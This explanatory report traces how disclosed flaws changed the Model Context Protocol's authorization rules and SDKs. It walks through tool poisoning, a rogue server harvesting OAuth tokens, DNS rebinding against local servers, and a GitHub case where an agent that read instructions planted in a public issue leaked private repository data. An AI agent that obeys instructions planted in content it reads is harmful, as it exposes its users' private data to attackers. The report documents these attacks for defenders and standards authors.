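# How disclosed flaws changed the Model Context Protocol specification and its official SDKs

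## How the Model Context Protocol works and how its rules are changed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use the tools and data of other programs and services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. It was partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which gave code editors one common way to support many programming languages. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that had adopted the standard. By July 2026, monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs, the code libraries developers use to build MCP programs) had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

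An MCP server may read a user's files, run commands, or act inside the user's accounts at other companies. A mistake in the protocol's rules, or in the software that implements them, can let an attacker do the same. Researchers have disclosed many such mistakes, and over the same period the maintainers of the standard have rewritten many of its security rules. The disclosures caused some of these changes, but standards also change because big customers need something or because an older standard already solves the problem. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how MCP works and who decides its rules.

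### One tool call

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It runs the conversation with the AI model and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), enforces security policies and consent requirements. The host contains one or more clients, which communicate using the protocol and each connect to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet.

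Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list with one entry. The entry gives the tool's name, `get_weather`, a one-sentence description, and a schema showing that the tool needs a location as text. The host gives this entry to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool and supplies the location, and the client sends the tool's name and the location in a `tools/call` request. The server replies in text that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes that text to the model, which writes the reply to the user.

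A server's developer controls both a tool's description and its result, and the model reads both. The message format doesn't stop a developer from hiding instructions to the model in a description, which is known as tool poisoning. The model can also call a tool that the user didn't ask for by name. The specification's main safeguard here is that applications should always let a human refuse a call, and clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them.

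The architecture also keeps servers separate from each other. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. But this separation covers only the connections. The host puts what its clients return into one model's context, so text from one server can still influence what the model does with another.

### Two transports

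A transport is the channel that carries the messages. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the program's standard input and output. This is simple and needs no network, but adding a local server to a host means running somebody's program, usually with the user's permissions.

Streamable HTTP is the Model Context Protocol's transport for servers on the web. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single address, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream of events. An earlier design, HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), needed two addresses, one for each direction.

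A developer can also run an HTTP server on a laptop for use only on that laptop, but a web page open in the laptop's browser may be able to reach it. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to check the Origin header, in which the browser identifies the site a request comes from, and to answer an invalid one with error 403. Until July 2026, a client and server also opened each connection with a handshake and could then keep a session, a feature the newest rules removed.

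### What the first revision left to implementers

The maintainers publish the specification in dated versions, or revisions, and the earliest is dated 2024-11-05. It set out security principles, including that users should understand and consent to what happens with their data and that developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution. But Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and that implementers SHOULD build consent flows, access controls and data protections into their own products.

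MCP follows a convention from internet standards in which MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The words carry these meanings only in capitals. In the first revision, from 2024, the central safety rule is that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lowercase "must". Read strictly, this rule was advice, and a host that ran every tool without asking the user broke no formal requirement.

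Authorization, meaning the rules for who may use a server and on whose behalf, was missing from the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) said that the maintainers were considering ways to add it and that clients and servers MAY negotiate their own schemes in the meantime. A remote server could require a key, run its own login page or admit everyone and still conform to the specification.

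### An OAuth login, step by step

The second revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), filled the gap in March 2025 by adding OAuth, the standard that lets an application act for a user on another service without the user sharing a password. The maintainers have since reworked the details. A login now has six steps under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The identity specialist Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, illustrates such a login with a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store, a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted.

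Four parties take part. The user owns the data, and the assistant's MCP client requests access to it. The file store is the resource server, which accepts access tokens and returns data. The authorization server is the login service that issues those tokens, and it may belong to the company that runs the file store or to someone else.

1. Discovery. The client sends a request with no token. The file store refuses it with error 401 and supplies the address of a metadata document, which lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts. The client fetches that document, picks an authorization server, and fetches the server's own metadata: the addresses for login and for tokens, and the issuer, which is the authorization server's identifier. The client keeps the issuer on record.

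2. Registration. The client needs an ID that the authorization server will accept. If the two sides have a prior arrangement, the client already holds one. Otherwise it can use the address of a client ID metadata document, a file that the client's owner publishes and the authorization server fetches. The older alternative is dynamic client registration, in which the client posts its details and the authorization server creates an ID and stores the record.

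3. User consent. The client generates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge. It keeps the verifier. It then opens the user's browser at the authorization server and sends along its client ID, the challenge and the address of the file store. The user logs in there and approves. The client never holds the user's password.

4. Authorization code. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code attached, and it should attach its issuer too. The client compares any issuer it receives with the one on record and stops if they differ. The code has now passed through the browser and into the client's hands.

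5. Access token. The client sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server, again naming the file store. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received in step 3. If they match, it issues an access token whose audience, the service for which the token is valid, is the file store. The client holds the token.

6. Use. The client attaches the token to every request. The file store checks that the token's audience is the file store itself, and returns the presentation.

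The verifier and the challenge together make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The challenge is an encoded SHA-256 hash of the verifier. SHA-256 is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, so a thief who intercepts the code in the browser cannot produce the verifier, even after seeing the challenge, and the authorization server will refuse to issue a token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), clients MUST use PKCE and MUST stop the login if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it.

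PKCE proves that whoever redeems the code also started the login, but not that the user meant to approve that particular application. A malicious application that starts its own login has its own valid verifier. PKCE also does not protect against a mix-up attack, in which a client mistakenly sends the code and verifier together to an attacker's authorization server. The issuer comparison in step 4 is there to stop that attack.

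Authorization remains optional for MCP servers. HTTP implementations that support it SHOULD follow the steps above. Implementations that use stdio SHOULD NOT follow them, since a local server takes its credentials from its environment, meaning settings present when the program starts, such as a stored key.

### Where a fix can go

The fix for a reported flaw can go into the specification, the project's best-practices guide, the code or defaults of an SDK, or a client application such as Claude or Visual Studio Code, and each of these binds different people.

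A MUST in the specification applies to anyone building a conforming MCP client or server, whatever their company or programming language, but it does not by itself change running software. A client and a server also have to use a revision that both support, so a product that stays on an old revision stays under the old rules.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is a guide published among the tutorials on the project's website. It complements the authorization specification and is meant for developers of login flows, server operators and security professionals. Although it is not part of the specification, it uses MUST freely, often in more detail than the specification does. For example, the specification has a single sentence requiring certain proxy servers to obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client. The guide adds what the consent page MUST display and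 how the server MUST name and protect its cookies. A product that follows the specification's sentence but ignores the guide's cookie rules probably doesn't violate the specification, but whether it violates MCP is arguable.

An SDK change can protect developers who have read neither document, provided that they install the update, but the protection also depends on how they use the library. According to the advisory on GitLab, servers created with a standard helper function in the TypeScript SDK now have a protection against hostile web pages on by default when they listen only on the local machine. Developers with a custom set-up who run such a server without authentication have to install version 1.24.0 and also add the protection to their own code. The SDK's own maintainers decide whether a protection is on by default, and under Model Context Protocol governance rules they may set processes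 for their component.

The maker of a client application can change its product without anyone's approval, for instance by adding a warning before a local server starts, but the change protects only that product's users. Client makers also adopt new revisions of the specification on their own schedules. On the day the July 2026 revision came out, Anthropic announced that support was still rolling out across its Claude products.

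### How the specification changes

Since July 2025, the main way to change MCP has been a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document modelled on the proposals used for the Python and Rust programming languages (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Contributors first submitted SEPs as issues on GitHub, which hosts the specification's text. Since November 2025, they have submitted them as files through pull requests, GitHub's form for proposing an edit, so that each file's history preserves every draft (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

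Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, as of late 2026, a proposal (SEP) needs a working prototype and, normally, a working group to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers, who have the final say over the protocol, meet every two weeks and accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. An accepted SEP becomes final once its specification text and a reference implementation exist, along with a conformance test if the change affects behaviour that a test can observe. Recommendations for hardening an implementation don't need a conformance test.

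The official SDKs do not have to implement a SEP before it becomes final, so a published revision can contain a rule that the SDKs do not yet enforce. The delay varies by SDK. The Model Context Protocol blog lists updated versions of the best-supported SDKs as part of the July 2026 release, with full support in the Ruby SDK announced later.

Some security rules never went through a SEP. Bug fixes and clarifications need only a pull request, and the Model Context Protocol changelog for November 2025 lists the 403 response to a bad Origin header as a clarification. The July 2026 changelog likewise cites a pull request, and no SEP, for deprecating dynamic client registration. The reasons for such changes are harder to trace, because a SEP must include a motivation, a rationale and a statement of security implications, while a pull request may come with a few lines of explanation or none.

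Deprecation is a slow remedy because the July 2026 revision requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Implementers may therefore keep using a method for at least a year after the maintainers advise against it.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic announced that the protocol's governance model would not change.

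There have been five revisions. The third, from June 2025, reassigned the roles in the OAuth login, as the Model Context Protocol changelog records.

| Revision | Main changes for security |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Defines the stdio and HTTP with SSE transports; has no authorization rules |
| 2025-03-26 | Adds authorization based on OAuth 2.1; replaces HTTP with SSE by Streamable HTTP |
| 2025-06-18 | Makes MCP servers OAuth resource servers; requires clients to name the server for which they want a token; adds the best-practices guide |
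| 2025-11-25 | Recommends client ID metadata documents; specifies error 403 for an invalid Origin header |
| 2026-07-28 | Removes sessions and the opening handshake; requires clients to check any issuer they receive; deprecates dynamic client registration |

### Grading the evidence

A link between a disclosed flaw and a later change is documented if the maintainers or the text of the change cite the disclosure as a reason. The TypeScript advisory is one of the clearest examples, because it describes both the flaw and the code that fixes it. A link is probable if the change came after the report and addresses the flaw, but the maintainers have not said that the report caused it. There is no known link if nothing public connects the change to a disclosure. Such a change may still have resulted from one, because researchers often report flaws in private and some of those reports may have left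 no public trace.

Dates alone can't show that a disclosed flaw caused a rule change, partly because a proposal can be much older than the rule it produces. The July 2026 revision dropped the opening handshake because of a SEP titled "Make MCP Stateless", which the Model Context Protocol index dates to 18 June 2025. If a researcher had published a flaw in the handshake in October 2025, nine months before the revision, that disclosure would look like the cause. It could have strengthened the case for the proposal, but it could not have prompted it.

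The dates on the specification's own pages can also mislead. The first revision's page on transports, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024), now requires servers to validate the Origin header to prevent DNS rebinding, a trick by which a web page makes the browser treat a local program as part of the page's own site. This requirement is missing from an older copy of the entire revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), and from another old copy of Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024). It was evidently added later without a change to the date, so a reader who relied on the date would conclude that MCP had guarded against DNS rebinding from the start.

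People close to the project give different reasons for the authorization changes of July 2026. Anthropic attributed them to the needs of companies that log their staff in through identity systems such as Entra and Okta. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation lists the new issuer check next to a compatibility rule that requires clients to declare a suitable application type when they register. Dissanayaka, an ambassador for the same foundation, presents the revision as a security-hardening pass that turns lessons from confused-deputy failures (programs tricked into using their authority for an attacker) into requirements. These accounts may all be true, but none mentions a particular disclosure, so they don't document a link between a disclosure and the changes.

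Even a stated security reason may not show whether a disclosed flaw prompted a change. According to the June 2025 changelog, clients must name the server they want a token for "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". The changelog entry describes an attack but doesn't cite a report of one. The defence comes from an OAuth standard older than MCP, so the maintainers could have adopted it after an incident or after reading the standard.

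## March to June 2025: the first authorization rules and the ban on token passthrough

The first MCP authorization rules came out on 26 March 2025. Within days, identity specialists objected that the rules pushed every MCP server into running its own login service. Under the revision of 18 June, servers no longer needed to do this. The revision also banned token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. The maintainers seem to have written the ban before any breach of that kind became public.

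### The March rules

The main example in the Model Context Protocol's March 2025 authorization page was an MCP server that both issued and accepted access tokens. The page also allowed a separate authorization server, but its rules for finding one made this difficult. A client had to take the MCP server's address, discard the path, and look for login metadata on the same host. For a server at `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp`, that meant `https://api.example.com`. If the client found no metadata there, it had to try the paths `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on that host. Whoever ran the MCP server therefore had to run a login service on the same host, or at least something that looked like one to clients.

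The March page also described a longer login for servers that rely on another company's accounts. The MCP server sent the user to the other company's login page and received that company's token. It kept this token and gave the client a different one that it generated itself. The *MCP auth spec review 2025-03-26* from Logto, which sells login software, points out that the MCP server was still an authorization server in this case, because it had to issue the client a token.

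A server that followed those steps was not passing tokens through, because the client never held the other company's token. But the page did not forbid the obvious shortcut of letting the client fetch that token itself and hand it to the MCP server. The page referred readers to a section of the OAuth 2.1 draft for how to check tokens, and did not mention a token's audience.

### What the identity specialists objected to

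Eight days after the revision, Aaron Parecki responded in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025) to developers who complained that the double role was too burdensome. He is director of identity standards at Okta, a large login provider, and an editor in the working group that maintains OAuth. Parecki agreed with the complaint but thought a small change would fix the problem. OAuth has always let different companies run the two kinds of server, and MCP's rule for finding the login service was the main obstacle to separating them.

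As a replacement, Parecki proposed Protected Resource Metadata, a standard under which the MCP server publishes a short file that names its authorization server. Work on the standard began in 2016, the OAuth working group adopted it in 2023, and it became RFC 9728 on 23 April 2025, about three weeks after Parecki's post.

But Parecki wanted each MCP server to have an authorization server that issues tokens for it alone, rather than share the tokens of a company's existing services. The post's example is PayPal, which had just launched an MCP server with its own login addresses. Those addresses showed the user no page of their own and sent the browser straight to PayPal's ordinary login, after which the client received a token for the MCP server only. Parecki thought it "a bad idea" for a client to hold one token that works both at the MCP server and at the company's regular API, and cited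 RFC 9700, the OAuth security guide, which recommends limiting a token to a specific resource server. He had made most of the case against token passthrough eleven weeks before the ban.

On 7 April, Den Delimarsky, who was working on the rules with Microsoft's developer and security divisions, opened a pull request to rewrite them. Pull request 284, *[RFC] Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, is under the user name localden (2025). Delimarsky's motives were mostly practical. According to *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a post on Delimarsky's blog, den.dev, attempts to connect MCP to GitHub and to Microsoft's Entra ID had kept running into problems, and the March rules required developers who weren't security experts to build OAuth flows from scratch. The post lists six benefits of the rewrite, the fifth of which is protection against rogue MCP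 servers that hijack credentials.

### A fake Spotify server

The rogue server got much more attention in the discussion that followed. Nate Barbettini, a reviewer, asked why clients had to name the service they wanted a token for, when OAuth 2.1 leaves this optional and many authorization servers ignore it. Delimarsky answered with a scenario from another participant, Will Bartlett. A user connects a client to Google's MCP server and to a malicious, unofficial Spotify server. The Spotify server rejects a request and tells the client to log in at Google, with permission to read files in Google Drive. A naive client follows this instruction, obtains the Drive token, and sends it to the Spotify server.

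The new design arguably made this attack easier. Under the March rules, a client looked for the authorization server on the MCP server's own host. Under the new design, an MCP server could name any authorization server, so a rogue server could name somebody else's. One reviewer objected that the client can't verify that it has been sent to the right authorization server. The same reviewer doubted that naming the target service would help much, because an authorization server that doesn't support the parameter may ignore it and issue the token anyway, and the client can't detect this.

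Participants proposed two stricter remedies. Clients could show the user which server wanted a login and where the user would log in, and ask before continuing. Or they could accept only an authorization server on the same site as the MCP server, unless the user or the company had opted out. The second would have been safer, but another participant pointed out that it would shut out small MCP servers that rely on a provider such as Okta, the very servers the rewrite was supposed to help. The June authorization rules contain neither remedy.

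There was also an argument for passing tokens through. A reviewer from Higress, which hosts MCP servers for APIs sold on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace, objected to the draft's ban on clients holding tokens for the services behind an MCP server. If the client can't hold the user's token, Higress has to store it, and a break-in at Higress would expose every stored token. A user may well trust the program on their own laptop more than a hosting company. The reviewer asked for SHOULD NOT in place of MUST NOT, and another participant agreed. Delimarsky replied that protecting an MCP server and giving that server access to other services are different problems, which is true but doesn't address the risk of storing tokens.

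On 23 April David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's creators, closed pull request 284. A shorter version, pull request 338, had gone into the draft specification that day, with further security changes to follow. The changelog therefore cites 338 for the change that made MCP servers resource servers, although people had debated most of that change under 284.

### The June rules

Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules of 18 June 2025, a protected MCP server is a resource server. It MUST publish the metadata file defined in RFC 9728, and the file MUST name at least one authorization server. When the server rejects a client that has no valid token, its response MUST include the file's location. The client MUST use the file to find the authorization server, and if the file lists several, the client chooses one. The June rules also removed the default login paths in the March version.

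The client also MUST include a `resource` parameter, defined in the Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707), both in its login request and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The parameter contains the MCP server's web address, for instance `https://mcp.example.com`, and the authorization server is supposed to issue a token for that address only. Clients MUST send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it.

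den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* explains the point of the parameter with a travel site. A user searches for a server to book hotels and copies the address `traveI.example.com` from a convincing blog post, without noticing that the last letter of "traveI" is a capital I. The fake server has copied the real site's metadata file, so the client sends the user to the real site's login page. The user approves, the client obtains a real token and gives it to the fake server, which can then use it at the real site.

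With the `resource` parameter, the client names the address it is connected to, which is the fake one, and the fake server cannot change that. The authorization server can refuse the request or show the user the odd address. If it issues a token anyway, the token is valid only for the fake site, and the real site will reject it. But if the authorization server ignores the parameter and issues an ordinary token, the real site may accept it. Delimarsky called the defence "best-effort" and wrote that the MCP steering committee was talking to Okta, Microsoft and Amazon about support for it.

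### One calendar token at an MCP server

The `resource` parameter affects how a client gets a token. The June rules also specify what a server must do with a token it receives. To see why this matters, suppose a company has one authorization server that two services trust: a calendar, and an MCP server that lets AI applications search the company's documents and book meetings. An employee authorizes a scheduling app to use only the calendar. The app receives a token that lists the authorization server as the issuer, the employee as the user and the calendar as the audience, along with an expiry time. The app is malicious and presents the token to the MCP server.

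If the MCP server checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time but not its audience, the token passes because it is real. The server treats the request as the employee's and returns whatever documents the employee could read, so the app gets the company's files even though the employee only agreed to share a calendar.

If the MCP server does check the audience, it finds the calendar's address instead of its own and returns a 401 error. The app can still access the calendar, as the employee allowed, but it gains no other access.

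Now suppose the MCP server skips the check and forwards the token to the calendar to book a meeting. The calendar checks the token's audience and accepts the token, because the calendar is its audience. So the downstream service can't catch this mistake. To the calendar, the request appears to come from the scheduling app, though the MCP server made the request on behalf of whoever had sent it the token.

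Conversely, an MCP server may receive a token that was issued for it and forward that token to the calendar. If the calendar checks whom the token was issued for, it will refuse it. Otherwise, it may accept the token as if the MCP server had already checked it, which makes the MCP server a confused deputy. The June rules allow the MCP server to log in to the calendar as an OAuth client in its own right instead and receive a second token, which it uses only for the calendar.

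### The wording of the ban and the reasons for it

The ban appears in several places. Under the authorization rules, servers may accept only tokens valid for their own resources and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". A server that calls another company's API "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". Clients MUST NOT send an MCP server any token that wasn't issued by that server's authorization server. The draft's rule against clients holding other services' tokens, which had worried Higress, is gone.

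The new best-practices guide came out with the same revision and covered three attacks: the confused deputy, token passthrough and session hijacking. An early copy states that a server "MUST NOT accept any tokens that were not explicitly issued for the MCP server" and lists the reasons under four headings.

- **Security controls.** A service may limit how many requests each application can make, or watch for unusual traffic, and such controls can depend on knowing who a token is for. If clients can use a downstream service's tokens through an MCP server that doesn't check them, they get around the controls.
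- **Accountability.** The MCP server may not be able to read a token that another company issued, so it can't tell its clients apart. The downstream service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source. After a break-in, investigators would have trouble working out who did what. The guide adds under this heading that a thief with a stolen token could use an unchecking MCP server as a proxy to extract data.
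- **Trust boundaries.** The calendar in the example trusts particular applications and may expect them to behave in particular ways. A forwarded token breaks those expectations. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token at the others.
- **Future compatibility.** A server that only forwards requests today may need security controls of its own later, and these are easier to add if it has had separate tokens from the start.

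The reasons aren't equally strong. The danger of one token that opens several services is serious and well known, and would justify a ban by itself. The last reason is closer to engineering advice and would hardly support a MUST NOT. The accountability argument is weaker when one operator runs both the MCP server and the service behind it, because that operator could keep good logs while forwarding tokens. The ban makes no exception for this case, presumably because a client can't check how a server is run.

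The ban also does not cover every server that holds credentials. A local server on the stdio transport can call another service with a key stored on the user's machine without breaking the rule, because the client never sent the server a token.

### Did an incident lead to the ban?

By June 2025 researchers and companies had disclosed several security problems with MCP, so the order of events allows for the possibility.

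| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The first authorization rules come out |
| Start of April | Researchers describe tool poisoning |
| 3 April | Parecki argues for separate servers and for tokens with a single audience |
| 7 April | Delimarsky opens pull request 284 |
| 23 April | Pull request 338 enters the draft specification |
| Late May | Researchers show how to steal private data through GitHub's MCP server |
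| June | Asana discloses that its MCP server exposed customers' data to other customers |
| 18 June | The revision with the ban comes out |

None of these disclosures involved token passthrough. Tool poisoning works through text that the model reads, so it succeeds even when every token is correct. In the GitHub attack described in sammorrowdrums's *MCP Vulnerability Catalog*, an attacker planted instructions in a public issue. The user's AI agent read the issue, fetched data from the user's private repositories and published it. The agent had valid access to all those repositories, and an audience check would not have stopped the attack.

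The Asana leak also seems an unlikely reason for the ban on token passthrough, although it looks more relevant because customers did gain access to other people's data. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the exposure affected around 1,000 companies and lasted 34 days. It attributes the leak to a logic flaw in how Asana's server separated customers' data, which can happen even if a server accepts only its own tokens. Parecki had also made the argument for single-audience tokens in April, before the leak.

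The drafts also suggest that the maintainers seem to have anticipated the problem by working from OAuth's general principles. An undated edit by Model Context Protocol to the draft specification added the passthrough section to the guide and refers to the ban as already in force. It also softens the specification's description of the danger, changing the claim that forwarding a token "introduces" the confused deputy risk to say that it "can potentially cause" the problem. The edit removes a list of general consequences, such as attackers moving from one connected service to the next. Neither version mentions an incident, and there is no known link between the ban and a disclosure, though a private report could have played a part without leaving a trace.

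Delimarsky's first draft made the `resource` parameter mandatory. By the time of the passthrough edit, the draft specification only recommended it, for cases where the authorization server supports it. Pull request 734 then required clients to use it. Delimarsky wrote that the new requirement addressed "a potential phishing problem" that a recent issue in the project's public repository had highlighted. The issue described a hypothetical attack. The weakness was in a draft, and the maintainers required the parameter before any published revision included the new way of finding login services.

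Nobody involved presented the largest change, the move from login service to resource server, mainly as a security fix. On the day of the release, Parecki (2025) thanked the contributors for making the rules "more compatible with existing OAuth systems".

### What the rules cost companies with existing logins

Most companies that want to offer an MCP server already have a login service, but many of those services don't fit MCP's authorization rules. *Authenticating MCP servers*, a guide from the developer tools company Speakeasy, uses the heading "The perfect world that doesn't exist" for the ideal case, in which a company publishes one metadata file and the client does the rest.

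Registration is the most common obstacle. The June rules still recommended dynamic client registration, although Parecki had warned in April that most commercial services would refuse to enable it, because anyone could then create a client and the company would have no record of who was behind it. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* later tested 660 authorization server endpoints and found that 27 (4%) supported dynamic client registration.

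In April, den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification* set out a few options for a company in the other 96%. Users can enter a manually registered client ID, which is inconvenient. The MCP server can also handle registration itself, but Delimarsky concedes that its developers are then partly building an authorization server again. Obsidian Security found that many companies had chosen this second option, building MCP servers that act as an authorization server towards the client and as an OAuth client towards the company's real login. These companies took on work that the June revision was meant to save them, and Obsidian Security warns that common mistakes in such servers can let an attacker take over a user's account with one click.

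The ban on passthrough adds a second problem, since a server that can't forward the user's token needs another way to access the service behind it. The June rules allow the server to obtain a separate token as an OAuth client but don't specify a standard way to do so. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) argues that the ban and this gap predictably led servers to use service accounts. Grafana's official MCP server, for example, takes a service account token from its settings. If several people share the server, their requests all reach Grafana under that one account, whereas forwarded user tokens would at least have identified each person. This arrangement complies with the ban but brings back the accountability problem that the best-practices guide gives as a reason for banning passthrough.

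Some developers acknowledged breaking the rule. One example is `rmcp-openapi-server`, a program that makes existing web APIs available as MCP tools. Its GitLab issue *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* states that the server forwards the client's token to the API unchanged. The issue also lists several problems to expect if the server became an OAuth client itself. That is understandable, since a general-purpose converter would need a working login arrangement with every API connected to it.

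Large companies also had complaints. Solo.io, the engineer Christian Posta's company, published *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, which finds "serious challenges" in the rules even after the June update. Another post on its site, *Enterprise Challenges With MCP Adoption*, cites its author's earlier description of the authorization specification as "a mess for enterprise". Solo.io has an interest in the subject because it sells software to these companies, but people without that interest, such as the maintainers of the GitLab project, had related difficulties.

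The maintainers have kept the ban. The 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol best-practices guide contains the same prohibition and the same four groups of reasons. But the maintainers have made logins easier for companies. According to the login vendor Descope (2025), whose guide has been updated to cover the July 2026 revision, an official extension now lets a company's identity provider decide which clients may use which MCP servers, without a consent screen for each employee. The MCP server's authorization server still issues its own token at the end of that process, and the MCP server still needs separate credentials for any service behind it.

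## June to December 2025: web pages that attack local servers

The authorization rules protect only servers that ask for a login. Web pages can reach an MCP server running over HTTP on a developer's own machine, because the browser runs their code on that machine. Many developers run such servers without a login because they assume nothing outside the machine can reach them. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious web page could take over a developer's computer through the MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing servers. By the time that flaw became public in June, the specification probably already required servers to check where requests come from, but the TypeScript and Python SDKs left the check off by default until December.

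### How a web page reaches a local server

Suppose a developer runs an MCP server at `http://127.0.0.1:3000`. The address 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost, refers to the machine itself, so a server that listens only there accepts no connections from other computers. But if the developer opens a malicious web page, the page's script runs in the developer's browser, so its requests to 127.0.0.1 come from the same machine as the server.

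Browsers limit this with the same-origin rule. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as `http`), a host name and a port. A script can read replies from its own page's origin, but it can read replies from another origin only if the server there sends headers that allow it. This system is called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Without those headers, the browser still sends some simple requests to other origins but withholds the replies from the script. Before it sends JSON messages of the kind MCP uses, it checks whether the server allows them, and it doesn't send them if the server doesn't. A local server that has no CORS support and accepts only JSON is therefore fairly safe from a script that addresses it directly.

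DNS rebinding gets around this. DNS translates domain names into numeric addresses, and a domain's owner decides which address it points to.

1. The attacker points a domain, say `attacker.example`, at a web server of their own, which listens on port 3000 like the target. The DNS record expires within seconds.
2. The developer opens a page at `http://attacker.example:3000`, and the browser loads the attacker's script.
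3. The attacker changes the DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script sends a request to `http://attacker.example:3000/mcp`. The browser looks up the domain again, gets 127.0.0.1, and connects to the developer's MCP server.
5. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the server as part of the attacker's site. It doesn't ask for permission, and it lets the script read the replies. The script can now list the server's tools and call them.

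According to Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*, the trick works because the origin is still the attacker's web page even though the address behind it has changed. The security company Tenable notes that whether it succeeds depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

The server can detect the trick from the request's Host header, which the browser fills in from the web address and a script can't change. In step 4, this header contains `attacker.example:3000`, so a server that accepts only `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` as hosts will reject the request.

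The Origin header contains the origin of the page that made the request, here `http://attacker.example:3000`, and a server with a list of allowed origins will reject that too. The server needs the list because the Host and Origin headers match, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the attack.

The Host and Origin checks overlap but aren't equivalent. If a script addresses 127.0.0.1 directly, the Host header looks normal and only the Origin header reveals the attack. But browsers leave the Origin header out of some requests, mainly simple ones that fetch a page, so a server can't rely on the Origin check alone.

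### The flaw in the MCP Inspector

The Inspector consists of a web interface and a proxy that passes messages between the interface and the server under test. To test a stdio server, the proxy has to start the server as a program, so it accepts a command from the interface and runs it. In versions before 0.14.1, the proxy did not check that the command came from the interface, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could run any program with the developer's permissions.

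Tenable describes three ways to reach the proxy. The proxy listened on all network interfaces, so an attacker on the same network could contact it directly. It also allowed requests from any origin under CORS, so a malicious page could send requests to 127.0.0.1 without a workaround. The third way was DNS rebinding, which an attacker hardly needed while the first two were available.

Lumelsky (2025), *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, written for Oligo Security, demonstrates an attack that uses another address, 0.0.0.0. Some browsers let a public page send requests to this address, and those requests reach programs on the local machine. Lumelsky traces this browser weakness back 19 years. Lumelsky also reports Inspector instances exposed on the open internet, which an attacker could reach without going through a victim's browser.

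It isn't clear who found the flaw first. Oligo reported it to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Tenable also says it discovered the flaw, and complains that some of the publicity didn't mention Tenable. It gives no date for its report, so the earlier researcher may or may not have been from Tenable.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives a publication date of 13 June and rates the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. The rating seems fair. The Inspector had over 38,000 weekly downloads, according to Tenable, and the Python SDK's quickstart guide encouraged developers to run a command that started it. A developer who did so and then opened a malicious blog post could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

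Version 0.14.1 added a session token, a long random string that the Inspector generates when it starts. Requests to the proxy must include this token, which a malicious page can't guess. The new version listens only on localhost and accepts requests only from the origins of its own interface. According to Lumelsky, it also verifies the Host header. Developers can still turn the token off through a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

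The CVE entry links this disclosure to the Inspector's fix by identifying the missing authentication and the versions that lacked it. But the fix protected only people who used the Inspector, so other local servers still needed a rule in the specification or safer SDKs.

### When the Origin rule appeared

The maintainers added the rule that servers MUST validate the Origin header to the first two revisions of the specification after publishing them. Early copies show this for the second revision, from March 2025. The rule is missing from the edit by Model Context Protocol that introduced Streamable HTTP and from an early copy of the revision on Glama (2025), but it appears on Model Context Protocol's current page for that revision.

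The rule probably existed by 29 May 2025, when the contributor ddworken marked a change to the TypeScript SDK, titled *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec* (2025), as ready for review. A reviewer of a similar change to the Java SDK quoted the rule on 23 June. The maintainers therefore seem to have written it in the two months after the March revision and copied it into the older texts.

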